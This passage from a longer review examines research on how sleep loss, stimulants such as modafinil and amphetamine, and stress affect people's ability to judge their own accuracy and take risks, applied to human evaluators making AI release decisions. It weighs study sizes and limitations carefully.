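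The evidence that several short nights reduce awareness of errors is stronger than the evidence that one sleepless night doesn't. The study of one sleepless night had 14 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also found no weakening of either brain signal, although the pooled studies of sleep loss had found it in both. Because the two studies also used different people, comparing them doesn't establish that several short nights harm error awareness more than one sleepless night.

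### One lost night and many short ones

During a release sprint, staff at an AI company probably have more five-hour nights than sleepless ones, so research on restricted sleep is more relevant to them than research on total sleep loss. There are fewer studies of restricted sleep, and the best-known is by Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues (2003). Science News' *Sleep debt exacts deceptive cost* reports that the researchers assigned 48 volunteers aged 21 to 38 to eight, six or four hours of sleep a night for two weeks, or to three days without sleep.

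Over two weeks, the performance of the groups on short sleep kept getting worse and ended well below its starting level, but the volunteers' ratings of their own sleepiness levelled off after a few days. Van Dongen and colleagues found that lapses of attention in all four groups increased with the total time people had spent awake beyond about 15.84 hours a day. Someone who sleeps six hours a night is awake for 18 hours, a little over two hours more than that, which adds up to about 30 extra hours over two weeks.

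The researchers concluded from ratings of sleepiness that the volunteers were largely unaware of their decline, and people often cite the experiment as proof that the chronically tired can't judge their own work. But sleepiness ratings don't measure whether people believe they are doing badly. A volunteer might get used to feeling sleepy and still realise that they were reacting more slowly. For this reason, Boardman and colleagues' review excluded studies that had only sleepiness ratings.

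Even so, many short nights could plausibly be worse for self-monitoring than one all-nighter. If tired people rate themselves lower mainly because they know they haven't slept enough, they may stop doing so once short nights feel normal. That could happen by the tenth five-hour night, whereas people remember that they have just stayed up all night. The 2024 finding on error awareness fits this account, but no experiment described here tests it directly.

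*Effects of sleep deprivation on performance* (1996), which combined 19 studies, also found that partial sleep deprivation did more harm than total deprivation, though it concerned performance rather than self-monitoring. Sleep loss affected mood more than thinking, so a colleague's bad temper may be a poor guide to how much their reasoning has suffered.

By contrast, Boardman and colleagues describe four studies in which people slept two to four hours for a single night. In all four, participants' ratings of their performance moved in the expected direction but often failed to match how well each person had done. A larger test of short sleep may settle some of this. Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *Too tired to know?*, the plan for the project behind Sundelin's experiment, includes a second experiment with 300 people and four-hour nights.

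### Tired teams

Safety judgments usually come from a team, whose members might catch each other's mistakes. Greer, Matthews and colleagues (2022) kept 22 people awake for 62 hours and had them play a cooperative computer game in teams (*O063 Impact of sleep deprivation on distributed team performance and cohesion*). *Sleep Deprivation Impairs Team Performance and Cohesion*, which Greer's group published in the journal *Sleep* in 2025, appears to be the full account of this experiment.

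Players scored points by dragging resources into a target zone and lost points by hitting barriers. Each player could see some barriers that their teammates couldn't. They could reveal a barrier to everyone, but this meant pausing for several seconds and giving up the chance to score. An evaluator who finds a bug in a shared test faces a similar choice between stopping to warn their colleagues and continuing with their own part of the report.

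Lutton (2026) reports in *Sleep deprivation impairs teamwork, productivity* that cooperation had noticeably declined after 21 hours awake and productivity had dropped severely by 36 hours. Lutton also reports that the teams overestimated how well they were working together, but this finding is the least secure. The teams rated their teamwork on a ten-point scale, and those ratings can't be compared directly with points in a game. One of the scores in the article is also higher than the scale allows. The 22 people made up only about half a dozen teams, which differed a good deal in how they coped.

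Safety+Health's *Researchers suggest working in a team when fatigued* describes a more encouraging result, from a 2011 study of 171 officer cadets who solved maths problems. Tired cadets did worse than alert ones when working alone, but teams of tired cadets did as well as alert teams. The researchers suggested that some members were less affected by fatigue and kept up the team's performance. Greer's players were physically apart and had to sacrifice their own points to help. A safety team may be more like the cadets if it goes through the findings together, and more like Greer's players if it divides up the tests and merges the results on the last evening.

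### Failing to update when the facts change

A person can know how accurate they are and still decide badly, for example by continuing to use a rule that has stopped working. Whitney, Hinson and colleagues at Washington State University studied this in *Feedback Blunting* (2015). They kept 13 people awake for 62 hours while another 13 slept normally in the same laboratory.

Participants had to learn by trial and error which stimuli to respond to and which to ignore. The experimenters then swapped the two sets without warning. The rested participants adapted, but the sleep-deprived ones, who had already had trouble learning the original sets, were severely impaired after the swap. Their skin conductance, a measure of sweating that rises with emotional arousal, also responded less when they were told whether they had been right or wrong.

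Lapses of attention didn't explain the failure to adapt, and sleep loss had no significant effect on a separate test of working memory. The researchers think a tired person may register an error but not adjust their next choice as they usually would. If so, a person could report their mistakes accurately and still keep making them.

An evaluator might learn on Monday that a certain warning in the logs comes from a faulty test set-up. An engineer repairs the set-up on Wednesday, and after that the same warning means the model is doing something it shouldn't. An exhausted evaluator may see evidence of this on Thursday and keep dismissing the warning. However, the volunteers had gone two whole nights without sleep, far more than most people lose in a sprint, so the result doesn't show how much of the problem remains after a week of five-hour nights.

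### Deciding on less evidence

People can also stop gathering information too early. *Effects of Total and Partial Sleep Deprivation on Reflection Impulsivity and Risk-Taking* (2020) reports two experiments on how much people gather before they choose. In one, 32 young adults took the tests after a normal night and after a night without sleep. In the other, 42 took them after five normal nights and after five nights of five hours' sleep. The five-hour schedule is among the closest in this literature to a working week at a busy company.

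Five nights of short sleep led people to decide with less information and take more risks in a card game. One night without sleep had neither effect on average. In both experiments, though, people who gathered the most evidence when rested relied on less of it when short of sleep, and people who were cautious in the card game when rested became more willing to gamble.

This would be worrying for a safety team, which presumably employs careful people, but it could partly be a statistical artefact. People who gather an unusually large amount of evidence on one day tend to gather less on another, however they slept. The average hardly changed after the sleepless night, so if the careful people gathered less, others must have gathered more. Chance variation alone would produce that pattern. This kind of variation can't explain why the average fell after five short nights, so that result deserves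 more weight.

### Taking more risk

Findings on risk attitude are the most contradictory in this literature. The idea that sleep loss shifts people from avoiding losses to seeking gains comes largely from two studies by Venkatraman and colleagues. One of them, *Sleep deprivation elevates expectation of gains and attenuates response to losses* (2007), measured brain activity while people gambled after 24 hours awake. Risky choices produced more activity than usual in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, and losses produced a weaker response in the insula. The researchers took this to mean that tired people expect more from a gamble and mind losing less. This evidence is indirect, since activity in a brain region can change for several reasons.

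The later study, from 2011, measured choices. After one night without sleep, participants cared more about increasing their largest gains and less about reducing their largest losses, according to Lim, Boardman and colleagues (2022) in *Sex moderates the effects of total sleep deprivation and sleep restriction*.

Other studies have not found the same thing. In one experiment that Lim and colleagues describe, losing a night's sleep made people less cautious about gains but also less inclined to gamble to avoid losses. Two studies of shorter sleep found no effect on risk preference, while another found that seven nights of short sleep increased risk-seeking. Neuroscience News' *Sleep Loss Impairs Decision-Making* describes a study of 56 adults who played a balloon game, a standard test of how much risk people will accept for a larger reward. Losing one night's sleep weakened the brain's response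 to outcomes but didn't change how much risk people took.

In an experiment by Lim and colleagues, 47 adults chose between pairs of gambles for real money, once when rested and again after either 24 hours awake or four nights of four hours in bed. Women became more cautious about gains after both kinds of sleep loss. Men became more willing to gamble over losses, but only after the sleepless night, and this result comes from about ten men. The groups are too small to justify worrying more about some colleagues than others.

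The way the researchers framed the choice had a more consistent effect than sleep did. Participants took more risk when trying to limit a loss than when trying to increase a gain, whether they were rested, sleep-deprived or on short sleep. A team that thinks of delay as a loss to avoid may be more inclined to risk a release, even when well rested. However, Lim's participants always chose between two gambles that differed in the spread of their payoffs. In a release decision, the loss from delay may be nearly certain, while the harm from release is unlikely but possibly enormous.

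Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, could help with such conflicting evidence, but the available ones address related questions. *Sleep duration and risk-taking in adolescents* (2018) covers only teenagers and does not establish whether short sleep causes the risk-taking. *A meta-analytic investigation of the effect of sleep deprivation on inhibitory control* pools 24 studies of 712 healthy people and finds that sleep deprivation makes them moderately worse at holding back a response, such as stopping a finger movement in time. That differs from deciding, after thinking it over, to accept a 4% risk of disaster.

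### When a colleague says "I'm tired but fine"

Suppose the evaluator who read the logs tells the person chairing Friday's decision that they are tired but fine. The chair can believe that they are tired but should give very little weight to "fine". Sundelin's tired participants placed themselves in the correct half of the group only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. The rested participants did so 59% of the time, so the chair has little more reason to rely on the same assurance from someone who slept well. Experienced evaluators may judge their familiar work better than volunteers judge an unfamiliar phone test, but this experiment can't show whether they do.

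The colleague may add that they have always coped well on little sleep. This could be true, since Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues (2004), in *Systematic interindividual differences in neurobehavioral impairment from sleep loss*, found that some people are consistently less impaired by sleep loss than others. But Leproult (2003), in *Individual differences in subjective and objective alertness in sleep deprivation*, reports that how alert people feel, compared with others, is unrelated to how alert they measurably are, though both differences are stable from one occasion to another. The colleague's past results after bad nights, if anyone has kept them, would therefore be better evidence than their feeling of coping.

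The chair also can't conclude that the evaluator's findings are wrong, or even that their stated confidence is too high. Baranski's volunteers stayed as well calibrated as before through three days of sleep deprivation, and tired people often underrate themselves, so lowering every probability from a tired colleague could make the estimates worse. It makes more sense to have someone recheck the findings the decision depends on.

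It helps to know how much the colleague slept on each of the past seven nights, because several short nights in a row may impair them more than they can feel, and coffee can hide some of the sleepiness. The chair can then ask which tests the colleague cut short, which finding they would recheck first, and what they changed after the last surprising result. Unlike a reply of "fine", these answers can be checked against the test records by someone else, though the experiments don't show that asking these questions prevents bad decisions.

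## Stimulants

People who are short of sleep may drink coffee to get through work, and some take stronger stimulants. Most of the research is on modafinil, d-amphetamine (the main ingredient of Adderall) and methylphenidate (Ritalin). Doctors prescribe modafinil for narcolepsy, an illness that makes people fall asleep during the day, and the other two for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

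A stimulant might restore an evaluator's wakefulness without restoring their self-monitoring. It could even do harm if feeling alert stops them from asking for a second opinion.

### Modafinil after a sleepless night

Baranski and Pigeau (1997) tested how well people judged their own performance while staying awake for 64 hours and doing sustained mental work. Participants took 300 mg of modafinil, 20 mg of d-amphetamine or a placebo, without knowing which, and did a visual judgement task and complex mental addition. The placebo group got markedly worse at both tasks over time but still judged their own performance about as accurately as before, like the men in Baranski's earlier study without drugs. The d-amphetamine group also judged themselves accurately throughout. The modafinil group overestimated how well they were doing, most of all two to four hours after a dose.

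*Modafinil, d-amphetamine and placebo during 64 hours of sustained mental work* (1995) appears to describe the same experiment. Its 41 military participants took their capsules late on the first night, early in the morning of the second night and on the third afternoon. Compared with the placebo, both drugs improved reaction time, logical reasoning and short-term memory, and reduced fatigue and sleepiness. Feeling more awake therefore can't fully explain the overconfidence on modafinil, because amphetamine also reduced sleepiness but didn't cause overconfidence.

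If the three groups were the same size, only about 14 people took each drug, and the modafinil group could have included several naturally confident people by chance. But natural confidence wouldn't peak two to four hours after a dose, so the timing is fairly good evidence that the drug was responsible.

*Effects of modafinil on cognitive and meta-cognitive performance* (Baranski, Pigeau and colleagues, 2004), a follow-up study, found a much weaker effect on confidence. Eighteen rested adults took a similar dose, about 300 mg on average, on one occasion and a placebo on another. They completed tests before taking the capsule and again 90 and 180 minutes after it. Modafinil reduced fatigue and improved motivation, reaction time and vigilance. On two of the tasks, participants rated their confidence in each answer, and they were well calibrated with or without the drug. When they rated their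 performance on a whole task, they tended to be more overconfident on modafinil, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The two results are compatible. The drug may cause overconfidence only in people who are already short of sleep, or 18 people may have been too few to detect a small effect. The hint of overconfidence appeared only in ratings of the whole task, the kind of rating a team lead gives before a release.

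In *Effects of modafinil on simulator driving and self-assessment of driving* (2008), eight men and eight women stayed up all night twice, taking 300 mg of modafinil one night and a placebo the other, and drove a simulator two hours after each dose. On modafinil they drifted less within their lane, but the drug had less effect on their speed control, their reaction time to a second task and the number of times they left the road. They also rated their driving more highly, and the researchers thought the drivers might have been overconfident on short trips. The drive began at the start of the period in which Baranski and Pigeau had found the most overconfidence.

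### The student pilots

The most recent of these trials, *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil’s effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation* (Van Cutsem, Van Puyvelde and colleagues, 2025), tested 11 Belgian military student pilots. The pilots stayed up for one night on modafinil and another on a placebo. In each condition they took the same ten-minute test ten times, pressing a key whenever a signal appeared. Before each test they predicted how well they would do, and afterwards they rated how well they had done.

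By four in the morning, the pilots on the placebo took an average of 383 milliseconds to respond and had 12 lapses of attention per test. On modafinil, they took 333 milliseconds and had three lapses. On the placebo, their self-ratings matched their reaction times to some extent, with a correlation of −0.35 for the predictions and −0.47 for the later ratings (negative because a longer reaction time is worse). On modafinil, their self-ratings did not correlate significantly with their reaction times.

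Van Cutsem and colleagues interpret the missing correlation as overconfidence, but a correlation measures whether ratings rise and fall with performance, not whether they are too high. Average reaction times across the ten tests also varied by only 20 milliseconds on modafinil, compared with 57 on the placebo, and the researchers acknowledge that this made changes harder to judge. All 11 pilots correctly guessed when they had taken modafinil, so some may have rated themselves according to what they expected the drug to do.

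Seven pilots on the placebo said at some point that they would be unsafe to fly, compared with four on modafinil. The pilots may have been right to feel safer on modafinil, because they were reacting faster, but nobody tested their flying.

How awake a person feels on modafinil may be a poor guide to how much it is helping. In this trial, the drug's effect on each pilot's reaction speed was very consistent from test to test (0.90, where 1 is perfect consistency), but its effect on their sleepiness was not (0.19). At four the next afternoon, the pilots felt sleepier after modafinil than after the placebo, yet reacted faster.

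These trials are all small, and two come from the same laboratory. Van Cutsem and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which modafinil did not change people's confidence. It seems more likely than not that modafinil makes some sleep-deprived people overestimate themselves for a few hours, but how much this affects real work is unknown.

### When a better worker is a bigger risk

A drug that causes overconfidence can still improve a person's judgments overall. Suppose a tired evaluator gets 60% of judgments right and reports 60% confidence in each. On a stimulant, the same evaluator gets 70% right and reports 80% confidence. Their expected Brier score improves from 0.24 to 0.22, because the gain in accuracy outweighs the new overconfidence.

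Suppose the team rechecks every finding held with less than 75% confidence. It rechecks everything from the tired evaluator, who makes 40 mistakes in 100 judgments, and nothing from the same evaluator on the drug, who makes 30. If rechecking catches more than a quarter of mistakes, more of them reach the final decision when the evaluator takes the drug. These numbers are invented, but a team that uses confidence to decide what to recheck could lose more from the evaluator's overconfidence than it gains from the improved accuracy.

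### Rested people

Many people who haven't lost any sleep take stimulants, hoping to think better than usual. In *Objective and Subjective Cognitive Enhancing Effects of Mixed Amphetamine Salts*, Ilieva, Boland and Farah (2013) gave 46 healthy young adults 20 mg of Adderall and, in other sessions, a placebo. For the group as a whole, the drug improved none of 13 measures of memory, self-control, creativity, intelligence and academic skill. The trial would probably have detected a medium-sized improvement in any of them, but not a small one. People who had scored below the median when they took no capsule did improve on three measures, but with so many comparisons, some of these improvements could be due to chance.

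Participants also rated how much the capsule had affected their performance, on a scale where 50 meant no effect and 100 an extreme improvement. The average was 55.2 for the drug and 50.3 for the placebo. Participants who reported more improvement were no more likely to have improved across the tests as a whole. This illusion of improvement was small, about five points, and concerned the drug's effect rather than the correctness of any particular answer.

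Older research on amphetamine is less reassuring than Baranski and Pigeau's result. Davis wrote in 1947 about British soldiers in the Second World War that a person on amphetamine "usually judges the effects more favorably than the experimenter" (quoted by Ilieva and colleagues). In a 1964 trial by Smith and Beecher, people overestimated their performance on a calculus test after taking a placebo, and overestimated it more after taking amphetamine. The evidence that amphetamine doesn't impair people's ability to judge their own performance comes from one experiment on sleep-deprived people, so it would be unwise to treat the drug as the safe alternative to modafinil.

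In a trial that used harder problems, stimulants made people work more and achieve slightly less. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 healthy volunteers methylphenidate, d-amphetamine, modafinil and a placebo in separate sessions at least a week apart. Participants solved knapsack problems, in which they had up to four minutes to choose, from 10 or 12 items, the most valuable set that stayed under a weight limit. An evaluation team with three days left faces much the same problem when it must choose among tests that differ in length and value.

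Participants found the best solution about half the time, and the drugs didn't significantly change that, but the sets they chose on the drugs were worth slightly less on average. They spent 29 seconds longer per problem on methylphenidate and 19 seconds longer on d-amphetamine, and moved six or seven more items in and out of the knapsack. The increases on modafinil were too small to distinguish from chance. With all three drugs, each move added less value. The first full set people tried also had fewer items in common with the best one, which suggests they were searching less systematically.

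Bowman and colleagues also report that people who made the most productive moves on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while the least productive rose above it. Chance could bring extreme performers closer to the average, but it wouldn't normally move them past it. But the effects of methylphenidate and d-amphetamine on individuals were negatively correlated, which is strange for two drugs that act in similar ways, so the reversal is less believable than the average fall in productivity.

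The volunteers didn't rate their confidence, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they noticed that their moves had become less productive. But a manager who saw somebody spend longer on a problem and try more options would probably take it for thoroughness.

### Caffeine

Caffeine is far more common than any of these drugs, but much less is known about how it affects self-monitoring. Researchers have compared it directly with the stronger stimulants. *Performance and alertness effects of caffeine, dextroamphetamine, and modafinil during sleep deprivation* (2005) describes a trial in which 48 people took one of the three drugs or a placebo after 64 hours awake. In *Effects of modafinil and caffeine on night-time vigilance of air force crewmembers*, Wingelaar-Jagt, Bottenheft and colleagues (2022) gave 32 air force volunteers caffeine, modafinil and a placebo on separate nights, after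 about 17 hours awake. Both trials were designed to measure alertness and performance, not whether people's confidence matched their results. An evaluator who feels sharper after coffee may well be sharper, but nobody seems to have tested whether they are also better at spotting their own mistakes.

### How many researchers take stimulants

The figure usually quoted for scientists' use of drugs to aid thinking, one in five, comes from a poll that Nature ran on its website in 2008. Maher (2008), in *Poll results*, reported that 1,400 people from 60 countries answered, and that a fifth of them had taken drugs to improve their focus, concentration or memory without a medical reason. Among these users, 62% had taken methylphenidate and 44% modafinil. They split about evenly between daily, weekly, monthly, and yearly or rarer use, so roughly one respondent in ten took such drugs at least once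 a week.

Nature called the poll informal. The poll followed a commentary that asked readers whether they would take drugs to boost their brain power, and people who already took them had more reason to answer. *Pharmacological Neuroenhancement in the Field of Economics*, which reports a similar online poll of economists, notes that critics raised this problem at the time. The figure is also 18 years old.

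Better surveys also produce conflicting estimates. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* reports that estimates of how many people in the United States and Europe have ever used such drugs range from 5% to 55%, depending partly on which drugs the survey counts. Jones and Newton (2024), in *Prevalence of the use of prescription stimulants as “study drugs”*, reviewed surveys of students in the United Kingdom and found low use overall, but a lack of large, representative studies.

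Evidence on stimulant use among technology workers is mostly anecdotal, and no survey appears to cover AI researchers. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Psychopharmacology Of The FTX Crash* (2022), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander at first implied that technology companies overused stimulants. Readers who worked in the industry replied that they and most of their friends took none. Alexander withdrew the remark and attributed it to selection bias, since a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area meets the people who want stimulants but not the ones who don't.

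### The argument over FTX

Alexander was writing about the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt in November 2022. An employee had reportedly said that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, wore a stimulant patch. Internet users then identified two items in a photograph of Bankman-Fried's desk: a bottle of adrafinil, which the body turns into modafinil, and a wrapper from Emsam, a patch containing the drug selegiline. Selegiline raises levels of dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, and some other drugs that act on dopamine can cause compulsive gambling. Many people concluded that the drugs had helped bring down the company.

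Alexander thought Bankman-Fried was probably using the selegiline patch, but that it probably mattered less than people supposed. Two studies found compulsive gambling in 2% to 8% of patients taking drugs for Parkinson's disease. Of the 32 affected patients, only one was taking selegiline, along with other drugs that were more likely causes. Alexander acknowledged that an effect too small to make a cautious person start gambling might still matter in someone who already traded cryptocurrency for a living.

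The question remains unsettled because no outsider knew the doses, whether Bankman-Fried took the two drugs together, or how much sleep they replaced. Alexander thought the drugs could have been anything from irrelevant to the main cause, depending on the doses. Complaints about recklessness also went back years. Falltide's *affected altruism*, drawing on Michael Lewis's book about Bankman-Fried, recounts that the whole management team of the sister company Alameda Research and half its employees quit in April 2018 because they thought Bankman-Fried, their chief executive, was too careless. That weakens the case that a drug made a careful person reckless, unless he was already taking it then.

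Another problem is that the case came to attention because of the failure. Suppose that 20% of traders take stimulants and that the drugs have no effect on their judgment. One in five spectacular failures will still involve a trader on stimulants. People will find the wrapper because they search the trader's desk for clues after a failure, and few people look that closely when the firm survives.

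A company might discover, after a bad release, that its lead evaluator had been taking modafinil. To blame the drug, it would need to know how well the evaluator had judged before taking it, and how well colleagues who took no stimulants had judged during the same weeks.

### Treatment and longer hours

These trials are no reason to distrust a colleague who takes a stimulant for ADHD or narcolepsy. Bowman and Ilieva both excluded people with psychiatric or neurological illness, and a drug's effect on a healthy person at three in the morning is weak evidence about its effect on someone whose treatment lets them concentrate on an ordinary working day. Ilieva and colleagues also cite a review that found more consistent benefits in people with ADHD than in healthy volunteers.

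But a prescription doesn't always separate the two uses. Alexander describes patients from San Francisco's financial district who wanted Adderall because they couldn't stare at spreadsheets for ten hours a day, and notes that the ability to concentrate varies continuously, with no natural line where ADHD begins. It may be more useful to ask how much the person sleeps, which a manager can do without asking about medication. Alexander thinks stimulants most often cause psychosis by making people feel they can get by on two hours of sleep a night, and that someone who takes them by day and sleeps normally might do better than someone who takes the same amount to work 130-hour weeks. This is one psychiatrist's clinical impression, but it fits the evidence on sleep loss.

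Van Cutsem and colleagues report that American, Indian, Singaporean and Dutch military pilots can get the stimulant modafinil under official rules to stay awake when they are already short of sleep and have to continue a mission. They recommend that people first take a baseline test to find out how the drug affects them, and suggest that pilots might need training in judging their own performance on it. A researcher who buys modafinil online to finish an evaluation overnight has probably had neither the test nor the training and, unlike a pilot in flight, can usually stop until morning.

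## Stress and time pressure

Even a rested, sober evaluator may face stress, such as having to defend an unwelcome result in front of executives, or time pressure, such as having to finish a test by five o'clock. The two often come together, but stress changes the state of the person making a judgment, while time pressure limits how much work can go into it.

The body responds to a threat at two speeds. Within seconds, the nervous system releases adrenaline and noradrenaline, which raise the heart rate and cause sweating. These effects fade within minutes after the threat passes. The hormone cortisol rises more slowly. It frees stored energy and slows functions that can wait, such as digestion. Doroc, Yadav and Murawski write in *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity* that cortisol stays high for 40 to 60 minutes after the stressful event. These chemicals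 also act on the prefrontal cortex, the region at the front of the brain that people use to plan and to judge their own performance.

### Cortisol and self-monitoring

The standard way to cause stress in a laboratory is a mock job interview. Volunteers give a speech to an unfriendly panel and then do mental arithmetic aloud. Reyes and colleagues put 120 Chilean students through this and measured the cortisol in their saliva. They then picked 27 students, nine each with high, medium and low cortisol. A year later, these students compared pairs of images and rated their confidence in each answer. Halfway through, an experimenter walked in and told them there was a problem with their responses.

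The groups had similar accuracy (about 83%) and average confidence (84%), but they differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The area under the type-2 ROC curve, which measures this, was 0.68 for the high-cortisol group, 0.73 for the middle group and 0.78 for the low-cortisol group. Because the groups were small, only the difference between the high and low groups was statistically significant.

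That gap would matter in practice. If a team is as accurate as these students, 17 of its 100 findings are wrong. A manager who rechecks the 20 least confident findings would catch about eight or nine of the mistakes if the area is 0.78, but only about six if it is 0.68. Picking 20 at random would catch three or four. (This assumes that confidence follows a bell curve for both right and wrong answers.)

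The experiment's weakness is the year between its two sessions. Students who react strongly to a hostile panel may always be worse at judging their own answers, even on a calm day, in which case the result reflects a lasting trait rather than stress. Reyes and colleagues reply that the groups had similar scores for long-term anxiety, and that the high group's heart rates varied more during the first half of the later task, which they take as a sign of stress. This evidence is indirect, and anxiety is only one of the traits that could be responsible.

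*Biological Stress Reactivity and Introspective Sensitivity* (2020) describes a similar experiment with 27 students and a gap of one week. Students whose cortisol had barely risen in the interview were better at judging whether they were right, how long they had taken to answer and how many items they had looked at. The first result is therefore less likely to be due to chance, but a lasting trait could still explain both results.

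In a drug trial published in 2020, members of the same research group dealt with this problem by raising cortisol directly. They gave 22 men 20 mg of hydrocortisone (synthetic cortisol) and 24 men a placebo. The men then did 300 rounds of the same kind of visual task, in five blocks. Self-monitoring, measured by the ratio meta-d′/d′, was worse in the hydrocortisone group during the first three blocks, but not during the last two. The men on hydrocortisone felt no more stressed than the others, and their average confidence was no different.

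Cortisol therefore seems able to impair self-monitoring without making people feel stressed, so they may get no warning. It's less clear how long the impairment lasts. The difference in self-monitoring had disappeared in the last two blocks, even though the hydrocortisone group still had higher cortisol. Each block had only 60 rounds, and the ratio normally needs about 100 answers, so the overall difference is more trustworthy than the pattern across blocks.

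### Felt stress and noradrenaline

In *Hot metacognition*, Smith, Bisby and colleagues (2024) tested 27 volunteers, nearly all women, before and after putting them under stress. The volunteers first took a picture-memory test at home. Some days later, they spent 12 minutes alternating between holding a hand in ice water and doing arithmetic while an assessor told them to hurry up. They then took the memory test again with new pictures.

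On average, participants' accuracy, confidence and self-monitoring did not change, but those who had found the ordeal worst had poorer self-monitoring afterwards. Of the separate ratings of stress, pain and unpleasantness, only unpleasantness was clearly linked to self-monitoring. The main analysis used only the test taken after the ordeal, so these people may have been worse at judging their own memory all along. The result therefore supports an effect of stress less strongly than the hydrocortisone trial does.

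Noradrenaline could also be involved. In *Noradrenaline blockade specifically enhances metacognitive performance*, Hauser, Allen and colleagues (2017) gave 20 people 40 mg of propranolol, a beta blocker that some performers take for stage fright, and gave another 20 a placebo. Confidence tracked accuracy much better in the propranolol group (their type-2 area was 1.26 standard deviations larger), mainly because they were less confident when they were wrong. Their accuracy and average confidence were the same as the placebo group's. This would fit a simple account in which noradrenaline rises under stress and makes it harder for people to sense their own mistakes.

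But a later attempt to repeat the finding suggested the opposite effect. In *Noradrenergic and Dopaminergic modulation of meta-cognition and meta-control*, Ershadmanesh, Rajabi and colleagues (2025) gave 30 people propranolol and a placebo on different days. They estimated a probability of about 81% that propranolol had made self-monitoring worse. That is far from conclusive, but it is hard to reconcile with a large improvement. Neither study tested people under stress, so these trials don't justify taking a beta blocker before a release meeting.

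### Blurred judgment without extra confidence

In these studies, stress and cortisol hardly changed average confidence, but some found a change in how well people's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. Stress seems to make people worse at telling what they know from what they don't, more than it raises their confidence. The evidence is a handful of small studies, mostly of young adults judging images.

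A team with this problem would look like the hypothetical team in crunch month B, so after a tense week a manager would be wise to recheck some of the findings the team is sure of, as well as the doubtful ones.

However, the visual experiments could not have detected overconfidence caused by a drop in accuracy, because the experimenters set the difficulty of the images so that everybody got a similar share right. In real work, nobody makes the task easier when an evaluator starts to struggle, so stress could still cause overconfidence like that in crunch month A.

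Stress does seem to lower accuracy on harder tasks. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (2016), a meta-analysis, found that stress impairs working memory and the ability to switch between ways of thinking. Doroc and colleagues tested whether these effects extend to complex decisions. On two days, 42 people, mostly university students, solved 72 problems, once after the mock interview and once after a harmless version of it. The problems were a yes-or-no version of the knapsack problems from the stimulant trial. People had up to 40 seconds to decide whether any combination of items from a set of eight would reach a target value within the weight limit.

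Participants got about 90% of the easy problems right and 69% of the hard ones. Among the 27 people whose cortisol rose clearly after the interview, accuracy was 1.7 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in the cortisol response. The researchers had expected stress to reduce accuracy more on the hard problems, but they found no such difference in this group. They did find one in the full sample, but with only one of their three measures of stress. Evaluators would probably never notice a fall of one or two points in their own work.

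### Stress and the willingness to take risks

Starcke and Brand's 2016 meta-analysis covered 32 laboratory studies of stress and decisions. On average, stressed people took slightly more risk, mainly in tasks where taking more risk led to worse results. They may have been worse at working out which choices were best, rather than fonder of risk.

Individual studies of stress and risk-taking have produced conflicting results. Parslow and Rose (2022), in *Stress and risk*, list 16 that used similar methods. Five found more risk-taking, at least among some participants, three found more caution, and five found no significant effect. In the other three, the direction of the effect depended on the timing, the type of gamble or the participants' sex. The findings on sex differences are also inconsistent. *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions* cites studies in which stress made men bolder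 and women more cautious, as well as one in which it made men more cautious.

Parslow and Rose point out that random mistakes can look like a change in risk attitude. In their experiment, people chose repeatedly between two coin tosses, one safer and one riskier, while the prize for the riskier one kept rising. A consistent person switches to the riskier toss once and stays there. Someone with the same tastes who occasionally clicks the wrong button will choose the safer toss a few extra times and appear more cautious. If stress causes more of these mistakes, a researcher who counts safe choices could wrongly conclude that it makes people more cautious. Only two of the 16 earlier studies had acknowledged this problem.

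The experiment had 194 participants, more than nearly all earlier experiments, and the researchers registered their analysis in advance. They expected stress to increase risk-taking but found no significant effect. They would probably have detected a difference of half a standard deviation, but could easily have missed one as small as the average effect Starcke and Brand reported.

Stress might also make people impatient, so that a launch on Monday seems worth more than a safer launch in six weeks. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, a meta-analysis of 11 studies, found no consistent tendency for stressed people to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. The rewards were sums of money, so the result may not apply to a company that fears losing to a rival.

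*Making decisions immediately post-stress* describes another experiment, in which people gambled less often straight after stress. The alternative to gambling was a certain win, which took no calculation, and the researchers suggest that stressed people may have chosen it to save effort. If that's right, the effect on a safety team would depend on which option takes the least thought. Stress would make the team more likely to release a model if it goes out unless somebody objects, but more likely to wait if the model stays in testing until somebody signs it off.

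### When a threat makes people take bad news seriously

Fear has a more consistent effect than stress in general. A meta-analysis of 68 groups (9,544 people) found that more fearful or anxious people took fewer risks and judged risks to be higher. The average correlation was 0.22, though results varied widely between studies. A frightened team might therefore be safer than a calm one.

The best evidence for this is from Garrett, González-Garzón and colleagues (2018), *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat*. They told 19 volunteers that at the end of the session they would have to give a speech on a surprise topic to a panel of judges, and showed them the room. Another 16 expected only to write a short essay that nobody would judge. Everyone then estimated their own risk of each of 40 misfortunes, such as burglary or card fraud. After each estimate they saw the average risk for people like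 them, and later they estimated all the risks again.

Someone who puts their risk of burglary at 20% gets bad news if they learn that the average is 30%, and good news if it is 10%. The calm volunteers' revised estimates followed the figures more closely after good news than after bad, as people's usually do in this task. The threatened volunteers used both equally, because they took more account of bad news than the calm volunteers did. The more their anxiety and skin conductance had risen, the more account they took of it. Cortisol didn't predict this, although the researchers had usable samples from only 27 people.

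Garrett and colleagues also sent the task to firefighters in Colorado, and 28 completed it while on duty between calls. The more anxious firefighters took bad news more fully into account. The researchers did not manipulate their anxiety, so anxious and calm firefighters may have differed in other ways too, but the result at least comes from people doing a dangerous job.

Some critics say the usual preference for good news doesn't exist. Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, reply that the critics' methods are flawed and report that the preference held up in three further tests. If the critics are right, the threatened volunteers may still have responded more to bad news, but it would be harder to say that the threat corrected a bias.

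These results don't contradict the self-monitoring results, because the tasks are so different. Garrett's volunteers received a clear number from a source they had reason to trust, while Reyes's students had only their own sense of whether they had seen the pattern. A nervous evaluator might respond properly to a colleague's report that a safeguard failed in 30% of attempts, yet be unable to tell which of their own findings is the weakest.

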